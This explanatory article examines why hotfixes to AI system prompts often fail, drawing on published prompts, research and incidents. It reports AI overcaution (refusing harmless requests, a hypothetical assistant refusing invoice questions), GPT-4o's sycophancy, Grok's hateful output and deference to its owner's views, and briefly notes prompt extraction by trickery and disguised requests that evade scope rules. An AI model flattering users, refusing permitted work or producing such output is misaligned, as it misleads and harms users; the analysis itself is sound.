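# Why quick fixes to an AI model's system prompt often fail

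## System prompts, and what it means to patch one

A system prompt is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that a company places before every conversation between a user and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users normally never see it. In the Claude apps, it gives the model facts that training could not supply, such as the names of the newest products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic, which makes Claude, revises the prompt from time to time to improve the answers, according to its *System prompts* page, which leads to the published versions.

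Editing a system prompt requires changing a text file, not retraining the model, so companies do it when a model misbehaves in public. Some of the resulting instructions look odd out of context. In April 2026 the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, included an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. The software developer Simon Willison collects such lines in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) he compared them to warning signs, which are usually evidence that somebody once did what the sign forbids.

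### From text file to tokens

More than one party can write the text a model reads. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, separates system, developer and user messages. Only OpenAI adds system messages, developer messages come from the business building a product on the model, and user messages come mostly from the person typing. Anthropic calls these businesses "operators" and, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes them as normally addressing the model through the system prompt. In everyday usage, "system prompt" covers both the provider's text and the developer's.

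A developer may not know everything in a model's system prompt. In August 2025 Willison sent only the words "current date" to OpenAI's GPT-5 through the API and got the right date back, which the model could only have had from hidden text. When he added his own system prompt asking for French, the model gave the date in French, so his prompt had supplemented the hidden text rather than replaced it.

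A chat window shows separate messages, but the model processes one continuous text. *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson in the AI agents course from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into a single prompt before each answer. The software also converts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tokens mark where one speaker stops and the next begins, but the lesson describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A model's context window is the longest sequence it can take in at one time.

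The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and every token already in the sequence can influence the next. Through a calculation called attention, the model works out how much weight each token should have for each other token. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* puts the number of pairs at n² for n tokens. A prompt of 4,000 tokens has 16 million pairs, and a new sentence of 30 tokens adds about 240,000 more. Most of these will carry almost no weight, but nothing in the design confines the new sentence's influence to the topic its author had in mind.

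### A patched function and an added sentence

Suppose a broadband company's website offers discounts that have expired. A programmer fixes the function that calculates discounts and leaves the function that prints invoices alone. The fix takes effect only where other code calls the discount function. If the programmer makes a basic mistake, the program will often stop and report an error.

Suppose the same company runs a support assistant on a language model, and one evening the assistant promises a customer a discount that ended months ago. Someone adds "Never discuss prices" to the system prompt. The next morning, another customer asks why the latest bill is higher than usual. The assistant can open the invoice, and the system prompt already includes an instruction to help customers understand their bills, but the assistant answers that it can't discuss prices.

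Whoever wrote the new sentence was thinking of offers, not amounts already charged, but didn't write that limit down. The system reports no fault, and the refusal is polite and grammatical, so the company will learn of it through a complaint, if at all. The opposite failure is just as hard to notice. A third customer asks whether the annual plan works out cheaper, and the assistant quotes a figure because, on that occasion, the general instruction to be helpful outweighed the new one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, explain that prompts differ from code because they are written in ambiguous natural language and run by a probabilistic model. The same question can get a different answer on the next attempt.

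Several terms from software engineering apply here. The added sentence is a *hotfix*, a small, quick edit to the system prompt meant to stop one observed fault without retraining the model. It is also a *rule*, one instruction that a tester can check separately for compliance, and more narrowly a *prohibition*, a rule that states what the model must not do. The refusal over the invoice is a *regression*, behaviour that was right before a change and is worse after it.

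An *eval* is a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring method for measuring how a model behaves. If the broadband company had kept forty typical support questions, ten of them about invoices, and run them before and after the edit, it would probably have noticed the refusals that same evening. The hotfix would have passed an eval that contained only the discount question. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a much broader suite, which measures how well models follow OpenAI's whole Model Spec.

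Hotfixes can themselves need fixing. In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, found that when someone asked its model Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web and returned a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added lines to the system prompt that described outside sources as untrustworthy on questions about the model's identity and advised against searching in such cases. Willison noted that the company later added the words "even when asked".

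In the invoice refusal, a model disposed to follow restrictive instructions without demanding reasons had decent grounds for taking "Never discuss prices" literally. Anthropic wants Claude to have that disposition, and gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing the weather. Anthropic reasons that a new employee would assume the airline did not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and would tell the customer that the subject is off limits. In another of Anthropic's examples, an operator demands "formal English" and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten about French speakers, or may really have wanted English. Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages, which is a sensible enough way to cope with an instruction whose scope the operator never specified.

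### What the ranking of instructions settles

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI puts its own fixed rules first, then system messages, developer messages, user messages and, last, a set of defaults that context alone can override. The summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this order. Anthropic's order is roughly Anthropic, then operators, then users, but the company calls this "not a strict hierarchy" because operators cannot remove certain protections for users.

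The ranking is a trained tendency and can fail. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that internally give too much weight to a user's request, so the request overrides the system prompt that should have blocked it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, including that training can never cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

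Even a perfect ranking would not resolve the broadband company's conflict, because "Never discuss prices" and "Help customers understand their bills" are in the same system prompt and have the same rank. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one message can hold many instructions, while models learn to work with fewer than five levels of privilege because those levels depend on a small, fixed set of role labels. Under OpenAI's tie-break rule, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority. However, its detailed wording refers to instructions in a later *message*, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to two sentences inside one message. If it did, the sentence the company added last would take priority, and the order in which faults were discovered is a poor guide to which rule matters more. Tian and colleagues expect unpredictable behaviour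 when there is no clear priority. The model may favour one instruction or produce a muddled response that tries to satisfy both.

### What deployed prompts contain

How often such collisions can arise depends partly on how much other text is already in the prompt. The largest count is in *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which merged four community collections into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Prompts averaged 5,630 words for chat assistants, 3,878 for coding agents and 1,368 for assistants with one narrow job. Lengths vary widely (for chat assistants the standard deviation exceeds the mean), so a typical prompt may be much shorter than these averages.

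Most of this text has little to do with values or dangerous topics. A simple program split each prompt into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block to one category based on its vocabulary. Instructions about tools and procedures took up 58.0% of the classified words, formatting and style 12.4%, and safety policy 5.4%. Among 4,725 lines containing forceful words such as NEVER or CRITICAL, 639 concerned tool use and 56 concerned harmful content. Negative commands made up between 29% and 37% of all commands, depending on the type of assistant. Patsakis and colleagues also flagged many files that contain conflicting instructions. They conclude that a system prompt resembles a configuration file more than a statement of values, but they grant that a single sentence can be decisive, so a topic's share of words does not measure its importance.

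For five Claude models they could set the version that Anthropic publishes beside a version that outsiders had extracted or reconstructed.

| Model | Expansion | Published version (words) | Observed version (words) | Published text found word for word in the observed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5.0 times | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 5.8 times | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5 times | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
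| Opus 4.8 | 7.4 times | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 times | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

The published texts average 3,080 words and the observed ones 20,215. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published texts and 8.9% of the observed ones, while tool instructions make up 17.1% and 57.2%, respectively. The observed prompts still contain more safety text, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,100, based on these averages. A twenty-word hotfix would make up about 0.1% of an average observed prompt.

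These figures need some caution. Of the 407 files, 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and nobody outside the vendors can confirm that they are complete or accurate. One person labeled the assistant types, and no second rater checked the labels. The program that sorted the blocks agreed with the reference label in 35 of 48 test cases, but the reference labels came from a keyword method rather than a human reader. The comparison of published and observed versions covers only one company, and the Sonnet 4.6 pair is doubtful because the two versions overlap so little. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which sorts real system prompts into seven recurring topics, also relies partly on community repositories, so it does not avoid the problem of provenance.

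The gap between public and observed prompts is still credible, because Anthropic confirms part of it. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and states that other chats use versions it does not publish. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports similar evidence. He asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks that follow the core prompt when particular features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence alone, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement and with the extracted texts.

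A hotfix to a system prompt can fail in three ways. The model may ignore it, it may damage behaviour that was right before, or it may be lost when software cuts or summarises text to fit the context window. Summarising a long conversation for this purpose is called compaction. Practitioners disagree about what to do. Some would still correct the prompt first, because nothing else is as quick. Others would manage it like software, with versions and tests. A third group wants fewer rules and more explanation, and a fourth would leave the prompt alone and fix the cause elsewhere.

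## The case for correcting behaviour in the prompt first

The main argument for correcting the prompt first is speed. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so bad behaviour in the model could reach a huge number of people in a day. A new sentence in the system prompt can go live within hours, and the developer can delete it just as quickly if it makes things worse. Training the behaviour out takes longer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a major update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, usually went through new training, then evals, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users.

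A prompt edit can also correct models that a company has already released. The November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a rule that Claude need not apologise to people who are needlessly insulting. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic added the same rule to the prompts for two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on 19 November. The company did something similar a year later with children's medicine. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page of prompts for that model, has no rule on the subject in the version of 24 July. By 30 October, the prompt included an instruction not to give a dose from memory if Claude could not find the product's label. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has the same text in its version of 9 November. Retraining an older model to fix one kind of answer would be hard to justify, but copying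 a paragraph into its prompt takes almost no work.

Some corrections concern events after training. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May, so its prompt includes a short notice about the suspension and an instruction not to deny that it happened.

Published prompts also let outsiders check what a company has changed. Willison keeps a dated history of Anthropic's prompts and compares each version with the last. He noticed that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 had gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Outsiders could not have read the same change if Anthropic had made it through training. Some blocks of the prompts remain unpublished, though. Anthropic also states that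 updates to these prompts do not apply to the Claude API, so a business building a product on Claude has to write its own correction.

### The GPT-4o flattery episode

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. As well as praising people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

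This is close to the best case for a hotfix. The fault was already affecting people, the proper remedy needed another day or more, and the edit could reduce the harm in the meantime. The edit also kept the rest of the update, including changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. A rollback removed those changes along with the flattery.

But the edit could not undo what the model had learned. In training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. One of them was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A sentence in the prompt could discourage flattery in each conversation,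 but the learned tendency would remain, and OpenAI still withdrew the model.

How much the edit helped is unknown. OpenAI gives no measurement of its effect, and its release tests for the update did not include an eval for flattery. OpenAI began the rollback so soon after the edit that there was little time to observe the effect of the edited prompt alone.

The prompt may also have been partly at fault. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote at the time that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix and found that the earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. The copies came from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing them (Fortune, 2025). Neither of OpenAI's posts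 mentions a faulty instruction. Both training and the prompt could have contributed, because a model that training had already made sycophantic might take an instruction to adapt to the user much further than its author intended. If so, the hotfix worked partly by removing an instruction whose effects nobody had foreseen.

OpenAI still listed changes to its system prompts among the longer-term remedies, along with changes in training, so it saw the prompt as more than an emergency fix.

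### Evidence that added text works

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the same model with and without extra text. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied faults that arise because developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A model can learn an accidental pattern in a chunk and then apply the behaviour in the wrong place. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13.

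They built an automated search to find such faults. A tester writes a description of the fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. One model then writes about 360 test questions, each combining up to five features, such as formal vocabulary or a request for a yes-or-no answer. The model under test answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. Features that appear in high-scoring cases become more likely in the next round. The search typically uses 15 parallel runs of up to 20 rounds each, and returns the worst cases.

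The search looked for five faults in models running without a system prompt and returned 75 cases for each combination of model and fault. For refusals of harmless requests, every case was a genuine violation in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% in Opus 4.5. For wrongly contradicting the user, the figures were 52% in Haiku, 39% in Sonnet and 9% in Opus. These are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures. The faults were repeatable, though. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 questions from each of several searches, reworded each one 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version, and the models generally still failed tens of percent of the time.

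Murray and colleagues then repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. A new search could reveal weak points in the prompted models that the old questions might miss. It found far fewer faults, and those it found were harder to reproduce. The researchers show the size of the drop only in a chart and add that the prompts "do not solve these issues".

This is good evidence for having a detailed system prompt, but weaker evidence for adding a sentence to one. The paper suggests two explanations for the improvement. The instructions may directly oppose the faults, or any extra text may help, whatever it says, because it makes the input look less like the short training examples that taught the bad pattern.

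An experiment on Tülu 3, a model whose developers have released all its training data, supports the second explanation. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true statements about inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it said he had not. Placing sample conversations before the question reduced these rejections, even when the samples were unrelated to inventions and even when they showed the model making the same mistake. Samples of correct behaviour helped more, so content mattered, but length alone seems to account for some of the reduction. A hotfix added to a prompt that is already thousands of words long would gain little from length. Testing Claude with an equally long prompt of irrelevant text would show how much the wording contributes, but Murray and colleagues report no such test.

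In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to a single hotfix, namely whether an assistant built for one purpose would turn away questions about anything else. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments, and ran them on 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't handle, and included a fallback reply and worked examples.

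Every assistant faced 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a general knowledge exam, each also in Chinese and Hindi. A separate model reworded the off-topic questions to look like legitimate business. The appointment assistant refused to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but did so when told the number was part of a "compliance audit". The table gives English results for four models before any correction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for legitimate questions and the average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

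| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% | 65.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0% |

Lei and colleagues then added a short instruction that directs the model back to the policy in its system prompt. Refusals of off-topic requests rose by 41 points for Llama-3.3 and by 27 points for the smaller Qwen-3 model. Another instruction, which focuses the model on what the user is really asking, produced gains of up to 23 points. These are the largest gains, not typical ones, and the models are well behind today's best. Still, a short instruction produced a large improvement, while an attempt to alter the models' internal activity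 directly gave little benefit.

The same results count against the hotfix in one respect. Llama-3.3 already had a written rule against off-topic questions, with examples, but it refused only about one in 24 disguised ones. A company relying on that rule would have greatly overestimated how often its assistant refused such questions. The extra instruction worked by making the model attend to the existing rule.

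The gains also concern refusals of off-topic questions, which a model can increase by refusing more of everything. Mistral has the highest combined score in the table, yet it refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The broadband company in the earlier example would lose customers with an assistant like that, however well it stuck to broadband. Before adopting such an instruction, the company would need to check the acceptance rate separately on its own customers' questions, because a higher refusal rate doesn't show whether the assistant still answers the invoice question.

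The search for chunky faults has a related limit, because it finds only the kinds of fault that someone has described in advance. A tester could describe a possible side effect of a hotfix and search for it, but only if someone already suspected it.

### Rules that leave and return

If a prompt can suppress a fault, a developer can use it as a temporary measure until training removes the cause. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, thinks Anthropic does this. He calls one new line in the Fable 5.1 prompt a "hot fix". It tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He guesses that the habit of using them was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late for training.

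Breunig then traced nine rules through four Opus models, from 4.6 to 5. They include rules against emojis, actions written between asterisks, bullet points and several overused words. Willison (2026) dates the Opus 4.6 prompt to 5 February 2026, and the first published Opus 5 prompt is from 24 July, so the comparison covers less than six months. Breunig concludes that training makes many rules unnecessary from one generation to the next, after which they disappear from the prompt. Some faults stay away after that, but others come back, and he gives "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually" as examples.

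Anthropic's published prompts mostly fit the pattern. The Opus 4.7 prompt of 9 November 2026 has no rule about "honestly", but all three published versions of the Opus 5 prompt do, in the same words as Fable 5.1. That sentence doesn't cover "actually". The emoji rule is in the Opus 4.7 prompt but not the Opus 5 one. Another of the nine rules tells Claude not to repeat a distressed person's feelings back in a way that makes them stronger. The first Opus 5 prompt lacked this rule, but Anthropic restored it by 30 October, after Breunig wrote.

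Breunig infers that the missing rules were removed because the model had learned the behaviour in training. Anthropic could also have removed a rule because it did harm, or to shorten the prompt, and it gave no reasons in the published texts. The rules that returned are easier to interpret, since a company has little reason to reinstate a rule against a habit the model no longer has. A developer who removes a hotfix after retraining therefore has to keep testing for the original fault, perhaps through several model generations.

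Suppressing a word may also leave the underlying habit intact. Opus 5 had been instructed not to say "honestly" since July. By 30 October, its prompt had gained a paragraph on plain writing that tells Claude to avoid stock phrases, and one of the two examples is "honest caveat". The model may have stopped using the adverb but kept the habit, though the new paragraph could equally be a response to a separate complaint.

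Other edits suggest that developers learn about side effects from users. Breunig worked from an extracted copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which includes a list of sensitive information. The previous version covered financial details in a single line that listed income, debts, credit scores and similar items. The new one adds that rent, bills, budgets, savings goals and the name of someone's bank don't count as financial details under this rule and that Claude may store them. Breunig infers from the extra detail that such requests had caused enough incidents to justify a rewrite. Most likely, Claude had declined to remember somebody's rent, so the new text would be correcting a problem that the old rule caused.

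The Fable 5.1 prompt also leaves out a passage from the Fable 5 prompt that told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, not to thank people merely for reaching out and never to ask them to keep talking. Breunig says he would love to see the data behind the deletion. He thinks that at best the rules had made conversations end abruptly, and at worst they had reduced how much people used the product. Anyone can read the prompt and see that the rules are gone, but only Anthropic is in a position to know whether users have come to rely on Claude more since it removed them.

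## The case for managing the prompt as software

Anthropic presumably knows why it removed the rules about over-reliance, but at many companies nobody could explain why a given sentence is in the prompt or what would happen without it. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls the problems that build up from such text "prompt debt". It includes prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation, and phrases such as "do not apologize" whose purpose everyone has forgotten. Prompts are especially prone to it because ordinary language looks self-explanatory, so people see little reason to write down what a sentence is for.

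On this view, hotfixes fail mainly because prompts grow one complaint at a time. Someone adds a sentence to address each complaint, often without reading the thousands of words already there, and nobody removes it later. The broadband company's "Never discuss prices" clashed with an instruction in the same file about explaining bills. A colleague who read the two sentences side by side could have spotted the problem before any customer did. Programmers have had the same trouble with code for decades, so they keep every old version and have someone else review each change. Dingler wants companies to do the same with prompts.

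He also has an economic explanation for why so few do. Developers run ordinary software tests after every change because the tests cost almost nothing, but a company running an eval pays for every call to the model. If the broadband company tried its forty questions five times each, and each answer took three calls, one edit would require 600 calls. Trying the new wording on a single question by hand is nearly free. If the company skips the eval, the complaints and incidents come later, when they're hard to trace to a particular edit.

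Checking the text of a prompt for mistakes is much cheaper than running evals on the model's answers.

### Searching a prompt for contradictions

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) examined the system prompts of three coding agents to find out how much such checks can catch. Coding agents are programs that use a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer. The three were Google's Gemini CLI, with a prompt of 245 lines, OpenAI's Codex CLI, with 298, and Anthropic's Claude Code, with 1,490.

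Mason split the prompt for version 2.1.50 of Claude Code into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand. The labels recorded what kind of instruction a block contained, which tools or topics it covered, and whether it was a requirement, a prohibition, advice or plain information.

He then compared the blocks in pairs, using five rules. These look for:

- a requirement and a prohibition that cover the same thing
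- two blocks that give the same instruction in different words
- passages that repeat each other exactly
- instructions with no clear order of priority
- instructions that depend on another part of the prompt without mentioning it

Applying every rule to every pair of blocks would have taken about 15,680 checks (56 × 56 × 5). The labels reduced this to 100 to 200 relevant pairs, since the rules can skip blocks that share no tool or topic.

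The comparison revealed 21 faults in the wording. Mason calls them "interference patterns", but he did not measure their effect on the model.

| Type of problem | Number | Example from the Claude Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | Always use the TodoWrite tool; never use it when making a commit |
| Overlap | 13 | The instruction to read a file before editing it appears in three places |
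| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice to run steps in parallel; a commit procedure with a fixed order |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools; a general rule forbids using the command line instead |

TodoWrite is a tool for keeping a to-do list during a task. The general part of the prompt includes "ALWAYS use" and "use VERY frequently", but the instructions for making a commit (saving a set of changes to a project's history) include "NEVER use TodoWrite". When a user asks for a commit, the model has to break one of these rules, and no error message will show which one it broke. Each rule may well be sensible in its own context. Mason suspects that different teams wrote them, or one team at different times. Once somebody notices the conflict, they can fix it by adding an exception for commits to the general rule.

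This is less serious than the count of four suggests, because all four contradictions come from a single clash. Two passages promote TodoWrite, while two others forbid it, one for commits and one for pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project). Mason counts each pairing separately.

The overlaps are less urgent. The three versions of the instruction to read a file before editing it differ slightly in wording but agree. However, a developer making the next hotfix may correct one copy and forget the other two.

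Mason judges that 20 of the 21 problems could be found without running a language model, though the exception in his text differs from the one in his table. But only two of Arbiter's five rules run entirely as ordinary code. A simple program could find the 20 problems only if somebody had already labelled every block correctly, which requires the careful reading that busy developers skip. Mason also drew up the list of 21 himself, and nobody else labelled the blocks independently, so there is no estimate of how many problems the method misses or flags wrongly.

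### Reading without a checklist

Fixed rules can find only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, so Mason also had language models read the three prompts and note anything interesting. Each model after the first also received the earlier notes, with an instruction not to repeat them. Ten models produced 116 findings about Claude Code, two produced 15 about Codex CLI, and three produced 21 about Gemini CLI. The readings cost 27 cents in total, not counting one that ran on a subscription.

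Some findings can easily be confirmed by reading the prompt. For example, Gemini CLI's prompt requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, but also limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids "mechanical tool-use narration". On a task that needs several tools, the model will break one of these rules.

The most serious finding concerned Gemini CLI's memory. The save_memory tool stores a user's lasting preferences, but separate instructions for compaction set a fixed summary format that has no field for them. Those instructions also describe the summary as the agent's only memory from then on, so Mason concludes that compaction must delete the saved preferences. Each component works properly alone, but nobody had specified how they should work together.

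Mason then found that Google had already filed an urgent bug report about the same compaction system, which could get stuck in an endless loop. Google's repair, merged in January 2026, added 748 lines of code and removed 56. It changed the order of the compaction steps and trimmed text to fit a token budget. Compaction worked again, but the summary format still had no field for preferences, and Mason sees this as fixing the symptom and leaving the cause.

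Mason also goes too far in treating Google's bug report as independent confirmation of the finding. The report concerned a loop, not lost preferences, and it isn't obvious that a missing field would cause a loop. He doesn't describe running Gemini CLI and watching a preference disappear. If the software reloads preferences from somewhere else after compaction, users wouldn't lose them.

In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about his own method. He had claimed that each reading continued until three models in a row voted to stop. That was true only for Claude Code, and the other two readings stopped at the first such vote. The difference matters because the ninth model to read Claude Code's prompt found 14 new items after the eighth had voted to stop. Mason also withdrew the claim that human review and agreement between models had guarded against invented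 findings. He had kept no record of which findings he judged correct, and the models could not confirm one another's findings because he had told them not to repeat any. Finally, he reduced his conclusion that different models notice different kinds of fault to a hypothesis, since models told not to repeat earlier findings would produce varied findings anyway.

The 152 findings are best treated as a list of things to check. The 21 labelled problems are more reliable, since anyone can compare the passages. Neither list shows how often Claude Code or Gemini CLI misbehaves, because Mason examined only the text.

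Mason argues that a company can't rely on the working model to report contradictions, because the model settles them by judgment and carries on. *ConInstruct* (2025) partly supports him. Six models gave 3,600 responses to instructions that contained conflicts, and mostly failed to mention the conflicts. But the models, especially the commercial ones, were good at detecting conflicts when asked to look for them. A company could probably use the same model to check the prompt, as long as it runs the check as a separate task before the prompt goes live.

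### Three changes to Grok

Changes to the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, caused public trouble three times in 2025. In February, users found that the prompt included instructions to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee "pushed the change because they thought it would help". The company reversed it after users complained. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces another post, in which Babuschkin added that the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. The employee had been able to change a public chatbot's instructions on a political subject without anyone else's approval.

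In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints in full. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody bypassed it. xAI promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not reveal who made the edit or what text was added.

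Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had put "deprecated instructions", old lines the company no longer meant to use, back into the prompt. They stayed live for 16 hours, although xAI had noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July.

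xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what each one did, and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two look harmless. One asked Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the other to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hateful posts, xAI found, the instruction about tone led Grok to match them. GPT-4o's instruction to adapt to the user's tone may have contributed to its flattery in much the same way. A reviewer who saw such a line alone would probably approve it.

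The measures from May were poorly suited to this fault. Requiring someone to review every edit to the prompt does little when a change elsewhere in the code alters the text that reaches the model. Publishing the prompts didn't help either. Willison searched the published history and found no trace of the line about offending people. He noted that xAI was updating the GitHub copy by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Dingler's definition of a prompt would cover this case, because it includes everything that determines the model's input, from the code that assembles the text to the version of the model. Software could compare the finished text with the last approved version just before sending it to the model, and raise an alarm if old lines had returned.

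Poor records also made it harder for outsiders to work out what had gone wrong. Over the weekend before the incident, xAI had added a line to its published prompt instructing Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Willison at first guessed, reasonably, that this edit was to blame, since it was the change he could see. xAI itself blamed different lines and kept a version of the permission in the revised prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new text required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

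xAI edited the prompt again in mid-July, for a fault with a different origin. Users had noticed that Grok 4, a new model, searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion. No published instruction required this. When someone asked "What do you think?", xAI explained, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It was part of the same round of edits as the fix for the surname question.

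A version history could not have identified a bad edit here, because the behaviour seems to have come from the model. Even so, xAI handled this hotfix better than the earlier changes, publishing the new text with an explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a developer noted in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Anyone who later found the line would know why it was there and when to consider removing it.

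### Owners, versions and automatic checks

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping similar information for instructions in general: an owner, a reason for existing, a fault the instruction is meant to affect, an event that triggers a review, and a condition for deleting it. If the broadband company had done this, the entry for "Never discuss prices" would have included the manager responsible for offers and the reason for the rule, which was that the assistant had promised an expired discount. A reviewer could then have seen that the rule was too broad and changed it to "Never promise a discount that is missing from the current list". The company might also have noted that the rule should be deleted once the assistant could look up valid offers itself.

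Keeping each rule in one place makes such corrections safer. Mason proposes merging duplicated instructions into a single statement that the rest of the prompt relies on, so a developer has only one copy to change.

Version comparison shows a reviewer exactly which words changed. Patsakis and colleagues compared the dated Claude Sonnet prompts that Anthropic has published and counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one release to the next. Few people could find all of those changes by rereading the prompt. Willison created a dated history of Anthropic's prompts by having a coding agent split the company's page into separate files with artificial dates, so that GitHub would display the differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises making changes in small steps, because contradictions are harder to spot in a large rewrite.

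Few companies let outsiders make such comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of the eight developers it covered, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their main products. The EU's code of practice for AI companies requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but this does not by itself give the public a history of changes.

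Automatic checks can also look for stale references, such as files that no longer exist or models the company has withdrawn. Patsakis and colleagues found that one 34,900-word Anthropic prompt contained 922 dates, web addresses, version numbers and similar details that could go out of date. Many were repeats (753 mentions of models included only 15 distinct names), but even 15 names are a lot to keep current by hand.

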